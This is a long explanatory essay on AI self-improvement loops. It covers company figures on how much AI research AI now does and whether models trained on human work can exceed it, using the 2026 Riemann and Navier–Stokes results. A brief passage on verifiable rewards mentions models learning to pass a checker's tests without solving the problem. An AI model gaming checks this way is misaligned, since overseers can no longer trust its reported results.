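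The strength of the loop does not depend on the scale of the capability index, although measuring capability in index points may seem to invite Thorstad's complaint about undefined intelligence. Stretching the index so that each point represents half as much ability would halve the effect of a point on research and double the number of points gained from better algorithms, and the two changes would cancel out.

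The conclusion depends heavily on the yearly growth in efficiency, which published estimates put anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The 15% threshold assumes a return of 1, which follows from efficiency tripling each year. If Ho's tenfold growth is right and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Gundlach's figure for the largest models would raise the threshold to about 18%.

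The 9% is also an average over two years in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If productivity grew 1.3-fold over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level after the next eight, the average would still be 9% a point, but the recent gains would be about 15%, roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called their calibration "very loose" and only a first draft.

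They also describe a way to estimate the missing quantity from spending. A better model does more useful work for the same running cost, and their method combines older estimates of this effect with the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI. By their figures, a company would reach the 15% threshold only if that share exceeded half. At the low end of the estimates, even spending the whole budget on running AI would not be enough. Companies don't publish this share. At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent on internal coding models grew 100-fold, so it must have been under 1% before that.

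The speed of progress alone can't show whether the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A system could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, because the early gains would be small. Progress could also be very rapid with the number below 1, for example if companies were buying more chips.

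### Naam's estimate and the replies

The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects it eventually to do so without people. But he thinks even full automation would face diminishing returns, and doubts it would lead to runaway self-improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. One of his main pieces of evidence is that OpenAI's models, working without help, reliably complete only short research tasks, much shorter than benchmark results suggest.

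A single assumption can account for most of the gap between Naam's range and the result of Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% is more than half of the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues treat a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research effort. If labour is only a third of the research input, roughly the share of a model's development cost that one estimate assigns to researchers' salaries, the same productivity gain raises research effort by only about 60%. The 9% then falls to about 3% a point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger to reach 15%. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace the fourfold one, the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger, even without correcting for labour's share.

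So a loop several times too weak is quite consistent with the available figures, though so is one that is close to the threshold. Naam himself warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next. His estimate also describes today's loop, and a loop that needs to be five times stronger could get there quickly if each new model helps researchers much more than the last. He partly answers this by arguing that successive improvements will cost exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise conclude, from their own model, that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

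Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. The most direct response to this is METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The estimate relies on Anthropic's private data and the company's own version of the capabilities index, so outsiders can't easily check it. It also doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself, because progress could double in speed and then stay at the new rate, as it would if a new tool made every researcher twice as productive.

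The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends the idea of a runaway by comparing AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that persistence and the ability to combine ideas from many areas help in both fields, and that researchers in both can check their answers. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

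Patel gives a good reason to expect AI to become very good at AI research, but his 50-fold gain applies only to labour. With no extra compute, 50 times as much labour doesn't quite double the research input at an elasticity of 0.5, and raises it about sevenfold at an elasticity of 1. A mathematician can often check a proof with little computing, but finding out whether a new training method works at large scale may require training a large model.

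### Temporary and narrow acceleration

A loop that sustains itself today may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of compute at first, cutting one part's use to almost nothing only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Further gains then have to wait until AI learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have limits on how much they can improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

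AI is likely to make the most progress where checking an answer takes little compute, such as making a model run faster. It may help less with choosing a model's basic design, where a proper test takes much more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples, based on the common observation that agents find the low-hanging fruit. The agents may speed up research a great deal at first, but much less once only the hard improvements remain. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that the more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is wasted or repeated. In Jones's equation this means a lower *λ*, which reduces the return to research.

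More chips could keep the loop going. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which better AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more computing power. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves can sustain each other. In the simplest case their strengths add up, so a research loop at 0.6 and an economic loop at 0.5 would be enough. But the economic loop is slower, because companies have to raise money, build data centres and connect them to power. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

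An acceleration might also be confined to the optimisation problems that speed up AI's own development. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration of all abilities, and expect it to favour software, games and mathematics. The acceleration could still broaden, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from very few examples or keep learning after release.

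## How much of AI research AI does today

The strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how much AI research AI already does and how much that speeds up the research. AI companies have published many figures on AI's share of the work but few on the speed of research. Nearly all the evidence comes from what *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

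Anthropic and OpenAI both use a description of AI research that the research group Epoch AI proposed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. It also rates how automated each task is on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says its ratings are quite subjective. It warns that future AI systems might make progress by routes unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

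### From choosing a question to training a model

People still choose the research questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents, reports that very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, although researchers have used them more at every stage of the work since January.

Within a project, researchers also make many smaller choices about what to try next. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, tested Claude on 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons,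 and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The test favours the model because it uses moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Real research contains both kinds of moment, and researchers don't know in advance which kind they're in. The test is therefore good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it can't show that Claude would run a project better than a person.

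AI agents can already design experiments well if they have a score to aim for. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the strong model closed between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

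AI has gone furthest in writing code. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the merged code rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. People wrote only part of the rest, which also includes code generated by other software and some of Claude's code that the company's tracking missed. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

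Engineers still direct and review the code, and at Anthropic their reviews have become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change there. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

Agents also do much of the work of running experiments. After a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them.

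Claude's largest measured gains come from making existing code run faster. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to speed up the code without failing any of the original checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures are useful for comparing models with each other and with people. But the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so, as Anthropic points out, the figures don't mean that Claude can make the company's real training runs 52 times faster.

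People still decide which results to trust, when to abandon an idea, and whether to scale up, pause or release a new model. But AI does some of the work of training new models. In July 2026, OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

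### Research without a score

Most tests of AI's research ability give agents a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that such benchmarks may not reflect how much AI automates in practice. In real research, people often have to work out what would count as a good answer.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of research with questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the AI agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables has received data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power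 for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did almost all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one software bug. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

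Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and pointed out many of the flaws that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

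The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the problem was specific to one system. This agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, since the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. But better models have come out since, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had restricted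 the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they can't write a good conference paper, though they might still depend on people for the next breakthrough.

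### What the companies' overall figures measure

Anthropic also summarises Claude's role in a single figure, its R&D Automation Index, using Epoch AI's scale. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" (level 4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

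The index counts only work that has reached level 4, so it can rise quickly when AI gets slightly better at many tasks. A task that moves from just below the threshold to just above it counts in full, even if the researcher saves only a few more minutes. At least 64% of the work was at level 3 in August, so the index could jump again without a comparable jump in the speed of research. Conversely, the index would not change if AI became much faster at tasks it already led.

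Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from other organisations access comparable to that of its own staff, so outsiders may soon be able to check the figures.

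OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

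For every eight-hour day a person works in OpenAI's research organisation, agents now run for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

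More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours also required at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim about an intern, whose definition includes human direction, but such a system is still far from working on its own for days. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. Ramez Naam, whose doubts about the loop rest partly on this evidence, saw an essentially flat trend in OpenAI's chart of real research tasks. The chart is weak evidence for either view because it leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and an AI system decided which of the others had succeeded.

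### Why most of the code can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding free, the other 60 hours remain, so the work runs 100/60, or 1.67, times as fast. AI now writes all of the code, but the researcher isn't even twice as productive. In general, if coding takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times as fast, the speed-up is

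1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is the same principle that Thorstad used to argue that one bottleneck can slow the whole loop.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 4 times as fast | Coding 8 times as fast | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

For someone who spends 40% of their time coding, making coding eight times as fast already saves most of that time, so making it instant adds little. Reviewing the code AI wrote also takes time. If the researcher in the example has to spend ten hours on it, the project takes 70 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.67 to 1.43.

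Some of the extra code is also much less valuable than the code people used to write. According to a guess in a post on Redwood Research's blog, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. But the company would probably have left most of them undone without Claude, so Claude did not save four years of an engineer's time.

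The calculation assumes that a researcher works on one thing at a time. Someone who starts several agents on different experiments and checks them in turn may finish many more projects a month, even if each takes as long as before. This could justify higher estimates than those in the table, though the researcher's attention and compute limit the gain.

Anthropic's own researchers give a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll, 130 of them compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was a fourfold gain. If that gain came only from saving time, AI would have to do three-quarters of their work. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, was weak evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Previous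 METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Even an accurate estimate of how much more productive AI makes researchers would not tell us how much it speeds up AI progress, because experiments also need compute. If researchers' work and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, then with compute fixed, making researchers 1.67 times as productive multiplies total research input by only about 1.3, and making them four times as productive doubles it.

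The few direct estimates of the speed-up are much lower than the figures for code. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. METR later estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, and guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, which is compatible with Anthropic's report. METR's margin of error is wide, so the true pace could be well above or below double.

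A 1.8-fold speed-up would still be very large for a field that was already moving quickly, and it would have happened while people were making the main decisions. METR criticized Anthropic's February report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

### Systems that improve parts of themselves

Some AI systems already improve parts of themselves with little human help. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, and another program tests and scores each new version. The system then makes further changes to the promising versions. The algorithms it has improved include some that its developers use to train its language model.

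The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites some of the code around its language model to make a new agent, which attempts a set of programming problems. The system archives the agents that do well and uses them to produce more. Because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, a better agent may also be better at making the next one.

Both systems therefore have a real feedback loop, but each improves only part of what it depends on. If a calculation accounts for 5% of the computation used to train a model, AlphaEvolve could reduce training computation by at most 5% by improving that calculation. The Darwin Gödel Machine always uses the same kind of test to choose between agents, and parts of its search procedure stay fixed.

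In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) concludes that such systems do not come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but have not got them to keep each other going. He thinks the equivalent for AI would be a system that keeps improving without people, given only computing resources, power and data.

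Klainerman is right that improving the parts of a system doesn't show that the whole can sustain its own improvement. But a loop can run without people and still slow down, as in Chalmers's example where gains halve with each generation. A loop that includes people could also speed up for years if each model made them productive enough. To judge whether the loop sustains itself, an outsider therefore has to look at both how much each improvement contributes to the next and how much people still do.

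Kirgis and colleagues saw how hard it can be to improve AI agents without a quick test. After their pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to change the agents' software to prevent the same failures. Fable put too much weight on a single run and made broad changes to the rules, none of which seemed to fix the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine can test a new agent on programming problems with known solutions, but checking whether Fable's changes had produced a better researcher would have meant letting the agent work for days and then asking an expert to read its paper.

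## Whether machines trained on human work can exceed it

A self-improvement loop can lead to superintelligence only if AI systems can become better than the people they learned from. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so some people expect their abilities to level off near those of the most capable people who wrote it. This version of the human-limits claim can be tested on existing systems, and mathematics has provided a good test since September 2026.

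### The inherited ceiling

The argument starts with what pretraining rewards. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the author wrote. If people write a word *w* with frequency *p*(*w*) at some point in a text, and the model gives it probability *q*(*w*), the average penalty is

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

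The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities, *q*, equal the proportions in human writing, *p*, so the ideal model copies people's mistakes as often as people make them. Suppose 70% of writers answer a question correctly and 30% make the same mistake. A model that matches these proportions has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.39, because it is penalised heavily whenever the mistake appears. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for being right more often than people are.

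Human text is also finite. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable public stock was about 300 trillion words and pieces of words, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Even if developers found more text by people of the same ability, training on it would only make a model imitate them more closely.

Developers can go beyond imitation by asking people to score a model's answers, but people can't reward a good idea they don't recognise as good. If a model gave a correct argument that no rater could follow and a wrong one that sounded convincing, the wrong one would get the higher score.

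Even a perfect imitator could exceed any one person, since it would have learned from specialists in every field. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A scientist reporting a measurement copies the number from an instrument, but a model predicting that number would have to work out the physics. So pretraining could in principle teach a network more than any of the writers knew. But its text would still resemble theirs unless something other than imitation determined what it wrote.

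### Evidence from chess and Go

The simplest way for a machine to outperform the people it learned from is to average out their individual mistakes. For *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on records of online chess games by players rated 1,000 or lower. The network played at about 1,500. On the usual chess rating scale, a player with a 500-point lead is favored by about 18 to 1.

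This worked only when the program nearly always played the move that the network considered most likely. Suppose ten players face the same position, and four find the best move while the other six each make a different mistake. Copying a random player would give the best move 40% of the time, but picking the most popular move would give it every time.

The method fails when people make the same mistake. If five of the ten players chose the same bad move, the program would always choose it too. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the games. Averaging also can't discover a move that nobody plays, so it produces play somewhat better than the crowd's but below grandmaster level.

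Self-play uses no human examples. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself. The training algorithm favoured moves that led to wins, and the opponent improved at the same rate as the player. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and lost six.

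In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) compared self-play directly with imitation. They trained an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, by self-play and a similar network on games between human experts. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This supports the inherited-ceiling argument's premise that predicting people and playing well are different skills, but the program rewarded for winning was not held to the human level.

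Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search, which means looking ahead through many possible continuations before each move. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search it reached 5,185, more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. During training, the network learned to prefer the moves that search had found, which made later searches better.

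Both methods rely on exact rules and an undisputed winner. Nobody can simulate a biology experiment or a business decision that exactly. If the scoring method is unreliable, a longer search will often find options that only look good.

### Rewards that a program can check

Language models can learn in a similar way from verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks their answers. But a model has to succeed occasionally, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Another problem is that the program checks only what its author thought to check, so a model may learn to pass the checks without solving the problem.

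Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those a model already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when they had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and eventually solved more problems. The paper concluded that training had made the models more reliable at kinds of reasoning they could already produce, but had narrowed their range.

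If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 80% looks like a new ability to anyone who gives the model only one attempt, although the original model could nearly always have solved the problem within 256.

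Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 that some of the original models' correct answers came from faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some tasks that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of made-up text operations, then rewarded it for combining them in pairs. It then combined more than two at a time, so it had learned something more general than the pairs it had practised.

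Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to already have an ability. A pretrained model gives some probability to every possible text, including a proof of any provable theorem, but a proof with a probability of one in a trillion trillion is out of reach in practice. Yue and colleagues' result suggests that reinforcement learning may not take a model far beyond its original abilities. This is little evidence for a ceiling at the human level, because the original model's limits need not match those of people.

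Training on text that models have written can make them worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and found that rare material disappeared first and later models wrote nonsense. Training works better when the answers are checked, because the check adds information the model did not have. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent programming puzzles and try to solve them, while ordinary software ran the code to check its answers. Without any human-written puzzles, the model outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of them, though it had still been pretrained on human text.

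Google DeepMind took a similar approach to mathematics with AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in 2025. The system works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A language model turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also practised on variations of each problem. A shortage of human text therefore limits AI much less in fields where software can check the work.

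### Mathematics since September 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether models trained on human work can exceed it, because the best mathematicians have failed for generations to solve some of its open problems. A model that solved one of these problems couldn't have copied the proof, since nobody had written one.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can ever lead to infinite speed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's flow does reach infinite speed, but with an outside force acting on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. OpenAI put the whole result into the proof checker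 Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026). In late November, the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they had not fully vetted it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result on 20 November, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Their 79-page paper is less certain. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof depends on, and that nobody outside the team had confirmed that their Lean statement matched the real problem.

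On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that had produced its Navier–Stokes result. Many included Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct, but mathematicians can't check papers as quickly as AI writes them. Other mathematicians have written up and extended the matrix multiplication result, which is one of the better-tested examples. Google has since posted six papers that it says its agents produced from an initial prompt without further human help. According to Bauschard, no outside expert had checked any of them as of 28 November.

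Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also released on 20 November, has been checked much more thoroughly. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from a known set of exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on one line. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct the day after the release. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

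Such checks are no use if the computer has proved the wrong theorem, so two separate tools compared Alpöge's statement with the library's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis and found that they matched. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof could be wrong only if every checker had a bug that happened to let it through, so it is very probably right.

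But the proof has not yet gone through the usual process for a mathematical result. At the start of December, no journal had published a complete, human-readable account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The prize rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. The Clay Institute's president said that the rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). A written version would be about 60,000 pages long, not the 250,000-plus that Alpöge first claimed as a joke, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

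### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge chose the approach. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he combined two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and steered the project towards a similar situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

He gives one example. Sergei Stepanov had already proved a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. His proof uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, as *x*<sup>2</sup> does at 0, which can be detected by differentiation. With whole numbers, there is nothing obvious to differentiate. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the length of the chain should be the square root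 of the size of the numbers under study. Alpöge thought this idea alone would astonish other mathematicians, but conceded that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

Experts had not expected this so soon. A week earlier, forecasters still predicted a proof in 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI and might take until 2050. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human had been about to find the proof.

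A person may have come closer than Conrey thought. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a manuscript of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on his own proof without AI. People using AI have since found possible flaws in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. Even if Masullo fixes them, Claude will have helped to solve the problem first, after generations of mathematicians had failed.

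Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician, so the proof does not show that Claude could have found it alone. But if the inherited-ceiling argument were right, a model's contributions would stop at about the level of the people it learned from. According to Alpöge, Claude supplied steps that neither he nor anyone in its training data had found. The strict version of the argument looks wrong, at least in mathematics.

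### Proving theorems and inventing concepts

Klainerman thinks such results leave the most important part of mathematics untouched. In his October essay, written before the Riemann proof, he argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that a proof mainly confirms what those concepts have revealed. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his ideas transformed algebra. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof.

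Klainerman argues that AI does well on famous open problems because people have already formulated the questions and developed the relevant concepts. A machine can then search the literature and combine techniques. He considers OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result technically impressive but of little use for understanding fluids, because the flow is extremely artificial and probably unstable. He also asks what penalty a training algorithm could reduce to get a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

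This last question is less damaging than it seems, because a training objective doesn't need to mention a concept for the concept to be useful in reaching it. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but produced people who invented calculus. Klainerman himself says that the best concepts turn hard theorems into natural consequences of a theory. Developers could roughly capture this by rewarding definitions that shorten many later proofs, although a short proof can still be obscure. Evolution also took a very long time, so its success doesn't guarantee that current methods will work.

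AlphaZero provides some evidence that machines can form concepts people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's network that did not appear in human play and showed examples to four top grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions involving the same ideas. People could therefore learn the concepts, although chess has far fewer kinds of things to form concepts about than mathematics does.

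Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman, a mathematician who calls the prediction irresponsible, says Tsimerman expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Observers can check this prediction. If mathematicians start to adopt definitions from AI because they find them useful, Tsimerman will have been right about definitions as well as proofs.

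The Riemann proof may provide some of this evidence once people understand it. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. By that standard, the proof should contain something new. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in OpenAI's October manuscripts mostly combined ideas people had already tried. At first glance, the full proof looked different to him, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. But Alpöge supplied the starting idea, so crediting Claude with a new concept will require separating its contribution from his.

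The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, understand, and gain insight from. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from their work, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will stop at human limits. A proof too difficult for people to understand is little evidence that machines are stuck at the human level.

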